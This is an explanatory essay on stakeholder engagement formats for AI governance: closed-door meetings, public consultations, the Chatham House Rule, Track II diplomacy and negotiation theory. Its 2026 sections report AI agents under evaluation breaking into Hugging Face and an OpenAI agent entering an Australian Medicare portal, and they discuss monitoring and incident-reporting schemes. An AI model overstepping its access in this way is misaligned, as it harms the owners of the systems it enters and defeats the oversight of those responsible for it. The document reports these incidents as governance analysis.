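# Multi-track stakeholder engagement for AI: closed-door discussions, public processes and expert dialogue

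## The three formats and what each is for

Stakeholder engagement means bringing outsiders into a decision that an organisation is about to make. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies use it for questions such as which dangers a developer should test for before releasing a model, or what rival states should tell each other about accidents. In closed-door discussions, company staff and officials meet under a promise of anonymity. In public processes, ministries invite written comments from anyone, or draw members of the public by lot to study a question together. In expert dialogue, scientists and former diplomats from rival countries talk when their governments find it hard to. Engagement is multi-track when several of these formats run side by side on the same question.

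### Stakeholders and engagement

"Stakeholder" began as a narrow term in management theory. *Stockholders and Stakeholders* (Freeman and Reed, 1983) traced it to a 1963 internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, which used it for the groups whose support an organisation needs in order to exist. Freeman later widened it to anyone who can affect an organisation's aims or is affected by them. Governments now use a wide definition too. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Open Government* (2017), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, defines a stakeholder as any interested or affected person or institution, inside or outside government.

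Under the wide definition, nearly everyone alive is a stakeholder in advanced AI. The 1963 definition is too narrow. An AI company's stakeholders would be its investors, engineers, chip suppliers and customers, but not a translator who lost her work to the company's product. The wide definition is better for public policy, but it doesn't help an organiser decide whom to invite, so the organiser has to settle that through the design of the meeting.

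Later OECD guidelines use "citizens" only for individuals in their own right, meaning the inhabitants of a place regardless of nationality. An open consultation can include both citizens and organised stakeholders.

The OECD recommendation describes three levels of participation. The first is information, which flows one way from government to stakeholders. The second is consultation, a two-way exchange in which the government defines the issue beforehand, supplies the relevant facts, collects views and reports back on the outcome. The OECD reserves the word "engagement" for the third and most demanding level, at which stakeholders get the opportunity and resources to collaborate in every phase of a policy, from choosing priorities to evaluating the results. People ordinarily use the word for all three levels, which is more convenient as long as they don't mistake one-way information for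 consultation.

Companies use the term "stakeholder engagement" even more broadly. In draft guidance, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI developers together with civil-society groups, lists focus groups, surveys, diary studies, community advisory boards and listening tours among the activities that companies count as engagement. It says companies do this to prevent harm, but also to avoid reputational damage and for public relations. In the draft's chatbot example, asking users which persona they prefer is user testing, while fuller engagement would also involve asking what happens to people who come to depend on that persona for health advice.

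### Four properties of a format

The most useful scheme for telling engagement formats apart comes from the political scientist Archon Fung's *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), which criticises an older scheme by Sherry Arnstein. In 1969, Arnstein arranged citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Fung objected that the ladder not only measures how much influence people have but also ranks more influence as better, even though an advisory role is the right one for some matters.

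Fung replaced the ladder with three separate dimensions. The first is who takes part, which he ranks from most exclusive to most inclusive. Trained officials and elected politicians are at the exclusive end. They are followed by professional stakeholders, who are paid to represent organised interests, and lay stakeholders, who are unpaid but care deeply about the matter, such as members of a school council. People chosen at random come next, followed by open meetings that recruit among groups that usually stay away, open meetings without such recruitment, and finally the whole diffuse public of media and associations. Fung points out that opening a meeting to everyone does not make it representative, because people who are wealthier, better educated or hold strong views are more likely to attend. Random selection is the best guarantee of a cross-section.

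His second dimension is how participants communicate and decide. They may only listen, or they may state a view or develop a new one. If the group has to reach a decision, it may bargain and count preferences, deliberate towards agreement based on reasons, or leave the matter to specialists' technical judgement. The third dimension is authority. In many forums participants learn something but have no influence on decisions. In others they influence officials indirectly through public opinion, advise them, share power with them, or (as in a New England town meeting) make the decision themselves. Fung calls the space formed by the three dimensions the democracy cube. An ordinary regulatory agency and an ordinary public hearing lie near opposite corners of it.

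Fung built the cube for direct public participation, and it leaves out disclosure, which matters a good deal in AI policy. If a dozen company safety researchers advised a ministry in a closed room and then again in a televised hearing, the cube would place both meetings at the same point. Yet hardly anyone would call them the same kind of meeting, and the researchers would probably say different things in each. Disclosure therefore has to be a separate property, which divides into attendance (who came), content (what they said) and attribution (who said which part of it).

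The fourth property is what the participants produce, which may be a joint report, separate comments, a signed declaration or nothing in writing. Fung's second dimension mostly shows up here, since people who take turns at a microphone produce individual statements, while people who deliberate can produce a common recommendation. Together, the four properties are who gets in, what outsiders learn, how the result bears on a decision, and what the participants produce.

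A closed-door discussion is an invitation-only meeting whose organisers do not publish or attribute what is said, and sometimes keep the guest list private. Its outcome seldom binds anyone. Participants take ideas back to their own work, and any written output tends to be a short summary without names.

A public process is open to anyone, or to people drawn by lot from the public, and ends in a published result that is usually advisory. The two common kinds are the open consultation, which collects comments, and the citizens' panel, in which a group drawn by lot to mirror a population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

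In an expert dialogue, organisers choose participants for their knowledge. Some dialogues explore options that governments are not ready to discuss, and may publish little. Others try to settle what the evidence shows, and these produce a report.

The three formats overlap because their definitions rest on different properties. A closed-door discussion is defined by what is disclosed, and an expert dialogue by why people are admitted. A private meeting of nuclear physicists is therefore both. Expert dialogues are often closed, but a public process cannot be, because its definition includes a published result.

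### The Chatham House Rule

Organisers around the world run closed-door discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute where the Rule originated, keeps the definitive wording. When all or part of a meeting is held under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or any other participant.

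Participants may therefore use what they hear at the meeting, but they may not reveal who said it or who attended. Suppose an engineer mentions that her company's safety tests miss a certain kind of failure. An official may revise a draft regulation in response, and a journalist may print the remark, but neither may say that she made it or that anyone from her company was there. If only two companies run tests of that kind, readers will guess the source, and the Rule can't prevent that. Full secrecy would stop the official and the journalist from using the information at all.

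The Rule is also less strict than "off the record", which in Chatham House's *Code of conduct* means that nobody may use the information for publication. The institute treats this as the option when the Rule is not strict enough. Most of its own events are on the record, so anyone may quote a speaker by name.

Ground rules for journalists in Washington are more detailed. The State Department distinguishes "on background", where a reporter may quote a remark and credit it to a "State Department official", from "deep background", where the reporter may not mention even an unnamed source and must present the information as her own knowledge. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) uses the same categories and adds one under which the reporter may use nothing in the story. The Chatham House Rule is stricter than background because even the phrase "State Department official" reveals the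 speaker's affiliation, which the Rule forbids. The Rule also forbids everyone at a meeting from identifying anyone else there, whereas a journalistic ground rule is an agreement between an official and a reporter.

Enforcement of the Rule depends on the host. Chatham House can end the membership of someone who breaks it at one of its own events, but takes no responsibility for breaches elsewhere, where the penalty is presumably not being invited back. The code advises hosts to make clear at the start whether the Rule covers all or part of the meeting, to record that agreement in writing, and to read the Rule aloud or send it round beforehand, since not everyone will know what it requires. It also says the Rule is not meant to conflict with competition law, which is relevant when participants work for rival AI companies.

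### The numbered tracks

Diplomats classify talks by how official they are, and much of the writing on AI dialogue between states uses the same numbered tracks. Track I talks are between governments. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* describes Track 1.5 talks as including both non-governmental experts and officials, with the officials attending in an unofficial capacity. Track II talks have no government participants.

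Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can depart from their talking points and test an idea on the other side before it enters the policy process. The channel can also stay open when official talks break down. Participants in a Track II meeting usually know their governments' positions but need not defend them, and USIP argues that the absence of officials can make it easier to get past an impasse. Neither kind of meeting can commit a state to anything. Both depend on transfer, the passage of ideas from an unofficial meeting into official policy, and USIP judges that they work best when they have some connection to the formal process.

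Track two diplomacy was practised before it had that name. According to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a retrospective from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa, the former Australian diplomat John Burton began convening "influentials" in the early 1960s. These were people close to power who did not make the decisions. He thought officials would only bargain. Burton's facilitators tried to get the parties to analyse their dispute together as a shared problem, and he used the method on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore.

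Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the name while attending meetings hosted by the Esalen Institute in California, according to Esalen's *Track Two*. CIPS dates the coinage to 1980. The term reached print in the winter 1981–82 issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, in an article that Montville wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson. *Foreign policy according to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981) was about Americans and Russians. Montville later quoted their definition in *Track Two Diplomacy*: unofficial, unstructured interaction that is "always open-minded, often altruistic" and rests on a best-case analysis of the other side. This definition covers the participants' attitudes as well as the format, so it would exclude a dull or cynical meeting of private experts. In Montville's more sober definition from 1987, track two explores possible solutions out of public view,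 without the demands of formal negotiation, to assist official leaders, and is no substitute for their own talks.

In dialogues on AI, the "private experts" can come from very different fields. The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A month later, Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in the two countries' Track II dialogues on AI had been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few AI scientists or people from industry. Such a group may discuss crisis communication well but struggle with how to test a model. Bringing in more engineers creates a different risk, because they know things that a rival would like to know. *Topics for Track IIs*, an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that participants could spread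 knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their own side's systems already are. Keeping participants anonymous to the outside world prevents neither, because the information leaks to other people in the meeting. IAPS proposes choosing topics with care and suggests, among other topics, lessons from regulation, red lines for AI development and governance frameworks for safety evaluations.

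"Track" has other meanings too, which causes confusion. John McDonald, an American ambassador, expanded the two tracks to five in 1989, and he and Louise Diamond expanded them to nine two years later. *Multi-Track Diplomacy* (Diamond and McDonald, 1996) treats the nine as a linked system. McDonald's *The Institute for Multi-Track Diplomacy* lists them as government, professional conflict resolution, business, private citizens, research and education, activism, religion, funding, and the media. These numbers identify sectors of society, not distance from the state. The peace scholar John Paul Lederach numbered the tracks differently. His Track I is a society's top leadership and his Track II its middle-range leadership, with the grassroots below, according to a report on peace processes by FBA, a Swedish government agency for peace and security. A middle-ranking official could therefore belong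 to Lederach's Track II but not, as an official, to Montville's.

Conference organisers also call the parallel strands of a programme tracks. A summit may have a business track and a research track, but those labels don't indicate whether anyone there speaks for a government. Fung's account of a small town in Idaho uses "track" to mean one format running alongside others on the same question, which is closer to its meaning in "multi-track engagement". Officials there keep their normal procedures for routine matters and add a participatory track of facilitated small-group discussions when an issue may prove controversial or when they cannot tell what the public thinks.

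### What engagement is for

Organisers seldom say which of several possible aims they have in mind, though the aims call for different designs. One aim is candour, which means getting people to say what they would not say in public, for instance that their own employer's safeguards are weak. Another is technical accuracy, or getting the facts right. A third is bargaining, in which parties with something to give up look for terms they will all accept and keep. Organisers may also want to learn which risks the public is willing to bear and for what benefit, a question on which technical expertise gives no special authority. They may seek legitimacy, which Fung says a policy has when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it. Finally, they may want accountability, which requires that outsiders can find out who argued for what and can make the decision-maker answer for the result.

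The table sets the formats against these aims. Its entries are inferences from how each format works. They are not measurements of performance.

| Aim | Closed-door discussion | Public process | Expert dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Strong, since no name goes with a remark | Weak where participants speak in public | Strong in private, weaker when members answer for a published text |
| Technical accuracy | Depends on the guest list, and outsiders cannot check | Good on lived and local experience, uneven on technical matters | Strong, if the experts know the right subject |
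| Bargaining | Strong, since parties can float an offer and withdraw it | Weak, since a public offer is hard to take back | Can prepare options but cannot commit anyone |
| Public values | Weak | Strong, especially when a lot selects the participants | Weak |
| Legitimacy | Weak on its own | Strong, if the decision-maker responds | Middling, and dependent on the experts' independence |
| Accountability | Weak | Strong, if the result and the reply are both public | Middling, and better with named authors and published reasons |

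No format is strong on every criterion. Candour and accountability conflict because anonymity lets people speak freely but also protects them from having to answer for what they say. Fung similarly concluded that no single design serves legitimacy, justice and effectiveness all at once, and two of his cases illustrate the problem. In Chicago, residents of 280 police beats meet the officers who patrol them and work out local plans. The meetings can be effective because a small core of residents gives many hours a month and learns police procedure. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, open assemblies took over decisions on the city's capital spending, and Fung credits them with large gains in water and sewerage for poor districts. That reform needed wide participation. It also needed real authority, because those who profit from an unjust arrangement typically ignore advice. A single format cannot both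 include everybody and ask each participant for twenty hours a month.

### Three hard cases

The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 are best described as closed-door Track I negotiations with some public speeches and a published declaration. By the test of admission they are not public processes, because people attend by invitation and not through open entry or a lottery. Anyone can hear the speeches from the podium, but governments negotiate the declaration in private. The published text records what they agreed, without showing who resisted which sentence or what the drafters dropped to win a signature. The Chatham House Rule already allows for mixed events of this kind, since it can cover just part of a meeting.

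An open consultation is harder to classify when a small group then redrafts the text in private, a problem raised by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Fung notes that decision-making often passes through several points of the cube, as when an agency takes comments at a hearing and its experts then decide alone. It therefore makes sense to classify the stages separately, as a public process followed by a closed-door discussion. The OECD definition of consultation includes feedback on its outcomes, so the private stage does not cancel the public one if the drafters publish the comments and explain which they rejected and why. If they explain nothing, participants have given the drafters free information and cannot tell whether it had any effect, so the process falls short of consultation however many thousands took part. Access to the drafting room also matters, because a company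 that commented in the first stage and took part in the second had two chances to influence the text, while most people had one.

Expert panels whose members are nominated by governments are hard to classify. An expert dialogue consists of people chosen for their knowledge, but a ministry may have chosen these members partly for their reliability. The definition therefore needs to account for who selects the members as well as why they are selected. Nomination by a government does not make a scientist a delegate unless the scientist also acts under its instructions. If members speak in a personal capacity, sign the findings themselves and can refuse a government's edits, the panel is an expert dialogue, though its membership deserves scrutiny. If members must clear their positions with a ministry, or governments approve the final text, the panel is doing Track I work at that stage, and readers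 should treat its conclusions as what governments were prepared to accept.

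## Closed-door discussions: what confidentiality gains and costs

Organisers keep discussions private mainly so that participants can speak candidly and bargain, and this reasoning is older than the Chatham House Rule. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret. James Madison, one of them, explained decades later that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to defend their positions, whereas in secret they could drop an opinion once they no longer believed it.

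### The argument for privacy

Most people in a political or commercial meeting answer to somebody outside it, such as voters, shareholders or an employer. These outsiders can't easily judge whether a concession was wise, so they tend to reward firmness. Speakers who know this take harder positions than they hold, and once they have done so in public, they can't change their minds without looking weak. Closing the meeting to outsiders removes the reason to exaggerate, so speakers can admit doubts or give way to a good argument.

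Politicians and negotiation scholars largely agree that talking in private lets opposing parties "share their perspectives freely", according to an American Political Science Association report quoted by IVN, a US political news site. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whom IVN also quotes, draws the moderate conclusion that reformers should ask in which settings transparency is most valuable and in which it does the most harm.

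Two of the premises are doubtful. Constituents don't always reward firmness, and a company that has just caused an accident may do better by apologising than by defending itself. Speakers also still have an audience when the public is excluded. An engineer at a private meeting on model testing may have her own vice-president beside her and a competitor opposite. The Chatham House Rule forbids both of them from identifying her outside the meeting, but her employer can still remember what she said.

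### A negotiator with a reputation to protect

Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) turned the argument about posturing into a game-theoretic model of bargaining by representatives. It built on Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, which defines bargaining as open-door if constituents can watch the entire process and closed-door if they see only the final outcome. The negotiator cares about both the deal and what her constituents will conclude about her.

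For example, suppose a negotiator represents several AI developers in talks with a ministry about how long the government may test a new model before its release. Suppose also that a complete win is worth 10 points to the developers, a compromise 6, and a collapse of the talks 0. The ministry is equally likely to be yielding or stubborn, and only the negotiator can tell which.

If the ministry is yielding, a hard demand wins the full 10. If it is stubborn, a hard demand leads to collapse half the time and to the compromise otherwise, for an average of 3, while an early concession guarantees 6. The developers would therefore like her to make the hard demand only if the ministry is yielding, and to concede early if it is stubborn.

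But they don't know whom they have hired. Half of all such negotiators are loyal, and the other half hope for a job at the ministry and always concede. Among four typical negotiators, the two disloyal ones come back with a compromise. One of the loyal ones meets a yielding ministry and wins, and the other meets a stubborn ministry and compromises. So one of the three who compromise is loyal. Suppose that being known to be loyal is worth 6 points to a negotiator, and being thought to have a one-in-three chance of being loyal is worth 2.

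A loyal negotiator who faces a stubborn ministry then has these choices, with the value of the deal first and her reputation second:

| Her choice | Open doors | Closed doors |
|---|---|---|
| Concede early | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Make a hard demand | 3 + 6 = 9 | Half the time 0 + 6, half the time 6 + 2, so 7 on average |

In public talks, the developers' representative makes the hard demand because the developers see her make it and credit her with loyalty, whatever the outcome. In private talks, they can't tell a hard demand that ended in compromise from an early concession, so she often gets no credit for making one. She therefore concedes, and the developers get 6 points instead of the 3 they would have got in public talks.

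The result depends on R, the value the negotiator places on her reputation. If the developers keep to their one-in-three estimate, she gains from posturing in public when 3 + R exceeds 6 + R/3, which happens when R is above 4.5. In private, she gains from it only when R is above 9. Between those two values, holding the talks in public is enough to destroy the compromise. Below 4.5 she won't posture in either setting, and above 9 she will posture even when her constituents see only the result.

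Confidentiality has a drawback in the same example. When every loyal negotiator fights in public, only disloyal ones concede there, so the developers know immediately whom to dismiss. In private, the developers can't tell a sensible compromise from a betrayal, and they lose 4 points each time a disloyal negotiator concedes when the ministry would have yielded. Constituents therefore gain more from watching the talks when they have more reason to distrust their representative.

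Negotiators can posture even when nobody doubts their loyalty. In Fingleton and Raith's model, constituents are unsure how well their negotiator reads the other side, and unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in open talks to hide their lack of skill. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* finds that openness can also strengthen a negotiator. In its model, constituents who watch the talks can end them after an offer fails, which makes the other side less likely to refuse an offer.

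Stasavage derived four hypotheses about when open or closed negotiation is better and who will prefer each. He found support for them in eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and in a more recent one about opening the deliberations of the EU's Council of Ministers. These disputes are good evidence of what politicians expected publicity to do, but they can't show how opening or closing a particular negotiation would have changed its outcome.

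The model also covers fewer AI meetings than its title might suggest, because it concerns people who bargain on behalf of others. When an AI company briefs officials about its own product, posturing for constituents is a minor problem compared with the risk that the company isn't telling the truth.

### The argument for publicity

The case against closed doors also rests on how an audience affects speakers. In public, a speaker has to offer reasons that other people can accept, and "this would cost us money" is seldom one of them. A developer that dislikes a testing rule because of the expense will have to give another reason, such as that delay would keep useful medical tools from patients. If somebody then proposes a quick route for medical tools and full testing for everything else, the developer will find it awkward to object. Speakers have to stay consistent with the arguments they have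 used, even if they were insincere at first, an effect the political theorist Jon Elster called the civilising force of hypocrisy.

Simone Chambers, another political theorist, argued in a 2004 article that both secrecy and publicity harm discussion. In secret, people can argue from narrow interests because nobody outside will challenge them. Before a mass audience, they are tempted to flatter it with shallow appeals. In her view, a public debate may be no more reasoned than a private one, and its quality depends a good deal on who the audience is.

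An older test, proposed by Immanuel Kant, helps separate defensible secrets from the rest. Kant held that a policy is unjust if its makers could not declare it without defeating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* contrasts this with Henry Sidgwick's view that an act might be right only so long as it stayed secret. Officials can pass Kant's test without publishing every fact, as long as they could defend the policy openly. A ministry could announce that it holds confidential briefings on unrepaired security flaws and explain why, but it could hardly announce that it had promised a company an exemption in return for praise.

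### What lobbyists do in private

In *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the civilising effect of publicity on business lobbyists. He chose them because they are presumably the most market-minded people in politics, so a switch from bargaining to public-spirited argument should be easy to see. He compared deliberative theory, which predicts that publicity makes lobbyists consider the public in their arguments, with negotiation theory, which predicts that publicity damages problem-solving and drives groups further apart.

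Naurin compared settings with different degrees of transparency, in Sweden and in the European Union. Sweden has given its citizens a right to see official documents since 1766, so a lobbyist who writes to a ministry in Stockholm has to expect strangers to read the letter. In a book on the same research, he compared what lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm told him in interviews they would do in given scenarios with a sample of lobbying letters that had previously been confidential.

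The results favoured negotiation theory, and Naurin judged the good influence of publicity to be overrated. But he also needed deliberative theory to explain lobbyists' behaviour behind closed doors, where they did more than bargain for their own interests. A plausible reason is that an official has to justify her decision to her superiors, so a lobbyist who wants her help must give her an argument she can repeat.

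These findings weaken the claim that privacy leads everyone merely to haggle. They don't show that privacy makes anyone honest, because a lobbyist can give a public-spirited reason and a false figure in the same letter. The letters are better evidence than the interviews, because the consultants interviewed only described what they would do. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI companies. Economists have looked for posturing in transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings, but organisers of private AI meetings rarely keep transcripts.

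### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The best-known closed discussions of AI in a legislature were the nine "AI Insight Forums" held in the US Senate between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened them with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators came to the first, along with guests including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions.

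Schumer closed his forums to the press and the public. At the first one, he moderated while senators listened, and they could submit questions only in writing. Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend and likened the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the closed doors and the ban on spoken questions. The ban is hard to reconcile with the usual defence of privacy, which is that politicians can think aloud when there are no cameras. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, so outsiders could read what guests had prepared but not how they answered one another.

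In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its eight chapters follow the topics of the eight forums after the first, including innovation, the workforce, elections, copyright and national security. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research, a sum that an earlier national commission had proposed. On regulation, it mostly asked Senate committees to consider legislation. Civil-society groups replied with a shadow report, complaining that the roadmap gave money to industry but few protections to the public.

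That outcome could have arisen because companies had captured the forums, or because four senators from two parties could agree on little besides spending. Without a record of the discussions, an outsider cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Private and public meetings in 2026

By September 2026 legislators again wanted private briefings, this time because of accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders would brief colleagues of both parties on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The private briefing was scheduled for 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The announced speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated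 the Hugging Face break-in.

Two days before that date, Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* lists his topics as the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure. A public session on these subjects would leave out most of what senators need to know. Sanders's briefing had less reason to be closed, since Hinton and Tegmark regularly give their warnings in public. Closing it may have let senators ask naive questions or agree with opponents without ending up on the news.

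At a private meeting with the White House on 4 August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The public could not find out which models it covered, what the thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room.

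A larger meeting followed on 29 September, when President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and officials. The lunch had 31 guests, two of them women, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, as did Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

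The signatories promise four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". House Speaker Mike Johnson was also at the White House, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summed up his position as a pledge of "steady hands" but no legislation.

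A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI faced public questions in Sydney from a joint committee of the two houses of Australia's parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that one of the company's agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. It adds that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, and that the prime minister made the matter public less than two weeks before the hearing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to the hearing. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went in his place. Both companies had stayed away from a separate Senate hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October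 1* (2026). *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic had asked for another date.

| Event | What stayed private | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders briefing, 16 September (as announced) | The discussion | Date, subject and speakers |
| Model-review framework, 4 August | The discussion, the text and the thresholds | That companies had agreed, plus details from unnamed sources |
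| White House accord, 29 September | The talks before the media briefing | The text, the signatures and what leaders told reporters |
| Australian hearing, 6 October | OpenAI's first notice of the breach and its internal review | Questions and answers, on Parliament's YouTube channel |

Witnesses at the hearing were invited, as the White House guests were. The main difference was disclosure, which was evident in what the companies said. Kwon began with an apology and admitted that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would tell Australian authorities about any such activity within days. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory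 incident reporting.

This is the opposite of posturing, since the audience wanted contrition and a witness who stood firm would have looked worse. Australians can now also hold Orr to his timeframe of "days", whereas the reported text of the accord contains no deadline. One hearing is weak evidence, though. The prime minister had already revealed the breach when Kwon admitted it, and it is unclear whether Kwon would have volunteered it at a public session in August.

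### What has to stay private

Some information that officials need would cause harm if published. If a company tells a ministry about a flaw that outsiders could use to steal its model, publishing the details would show thieves how to do it before the flaw is fixed. Similarly, a government wants to know early if an unreleased model can break into power stations, but so do attackers, competitors and investors. The presidential order of June 2026 that led to the review framework accordingly allowed officials to classify the tests used to determine which models the framework covers, and gave the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

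This justification covers fewer secrets than companies keep. A security flaw needs to stay secret only until somebody fixes it, and never from the people it endangers. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter between technical people. OpenAI could have called the Australian government in confidence in August and still protected every secret it had good reason to protect.

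Some confidential contacts have nothing to do with security. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), released an OpenAI email with the subject line "Confidential briefing" under freedom-of-information law. In it, OpenAI said it planned to announce an Australian office, would probably give the story to a local journalist as an exclusive, and wanted to know whether the minister would like to comment. The prime minister's department, PM&C, released a request for a meeting about OpenAI's proposed partnerships with national governments, which would include those countries investing in its Stargate data-centre project. Companies are entitled to keep business plans quiet for a while, but marking an email "confidential" shows only that the sender wants it kept private.

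### The costs, and what might reduce them

Critics of closed-door discussions most often mention the risk of capture. Officials who rely on a few companies for information have reasons to keep those companies content, and in private nobody else sees them do so. As a remedy for legislatures, *Secret Government* (2021) proposes that representatives deliberate behind closed doors, but only with specific forms of outside accountability and a particular method of selecting participants. For a meeting on AI, the equivalent might be a published guest list, seats for critics, and a convenor who has to explain the eventual decision. US advisory-committee law similarly requires many outside groups to be balanced and keep records. Under the Chatham House Rule, the host would have to agree the public list with participants beforehand.

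Publishing participants' names does not by itself prevent capture. The signatories of the White House accord are public, but the accord still leaves the regulated companies to check themselves. Public bodies attract the same suspicion. GetUp, an Australian campaign group, complained that the two main political groupings, Labor and the Coalition, dominate the joint committee that questioned Kwon.

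People outside the room may also get a worse deal. In Agranov and Tergiman's experiment, reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, participants who had to compete for favours from those in power used private channels to make back-room deals. When all communication was public, participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. The participants had no security flaws to keep confidential, so the experiment measured this harm from privacy but not the benefit of protecting such information. The result still fits the fears of smaller AI companies. Nolan found that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit their models under the August framework. Some worried that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

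Publishing the rule and keeping only the sensitive test secret would remedy the exclusion. Smaller developers could then object before the government settles the terms. They could learn who qualifies, how long a review takes and who sees the model, none of which would help an attacker. Representative Lori Trahan wants to go further and move oversight to a civilian agency, where it "can be seen and questioned". Her proposal would widen access, but the agency would still have to decide which evidence to withhold, so it would still need some closed sessions.

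The hardest problem is that outsiders cannot check some claims. A company can tell officials in private that its safeguards work, or that a rival's don't, with no independent expert there to object. Holding the meeting in public doesn't fully solve this. Orr told the Australian committee in public that Anthropic had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". According to KBC, the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. The committee could not examine them.

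Somebody independent therefore needs access to the evidence and a duty to report outside the company. The accord brings in an outside auditor, but according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence, but the public will have to rely on the board's account of the findings. An auditor could send the full report to a regulator and publish a summary without the dangerous details.

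Both companies told the Australians they would accept mandatory incident reporting, which would deal with delays like the one between August and 10 September. It would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI itself had not yet noticed the breach. To catch an incident that early, an outside evaluator would need to read the logs while the agents are running.

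## Unofficial expert dialogue between rival states

A government can order a company on its own territory to show its logs to an outside evaluator, but it cannot order laboratories in a rival country to do the same. Its officials may hesitate even to ask about a danger, since the question would reveal that it worries them. Track II meetings, in which private experts from both countries talk without officials, offer another way to get information.

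### How ideas reach officials

Governments tolerate these meetings because they can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running dialogue with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Suppose an American professor proposes that the two armed forces tell each other about AI accidents within a day. If the Chinese participants think this is hopeless, she can drop it, and no American official has made an offer that Beijing can treat as a concession or Congress can attack. If they are interested, both sides can ask whether their governments would consider it. If an official had made the proposal, the reply would have become a government's position, which is much harder to revise than a professor's opinion.

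Edelman also argues that officials don't have time to spend a hundred hours on one subject or write a fifty-page study of it, so they rely on outsiders who do.

The results of these dialogues reach officials by several routes, and private briefings are the simplest. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a May 2024 meeting whose American participants met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former official, said people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Intelligence collection is another route. A former senior US official in the group assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report might carry their message to Beijing faster.

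Participants can also take office. Jerome Wiesner attended a conference of American and Soviet scientists in Moscow in late 1960, and a few weeks later he was President Kennedy's science adviser. Finally, a group can publish a statement, which reaches officials who don't know anyone in the meeting. The wording is cautious, since everyone who signs has to defend it at home.

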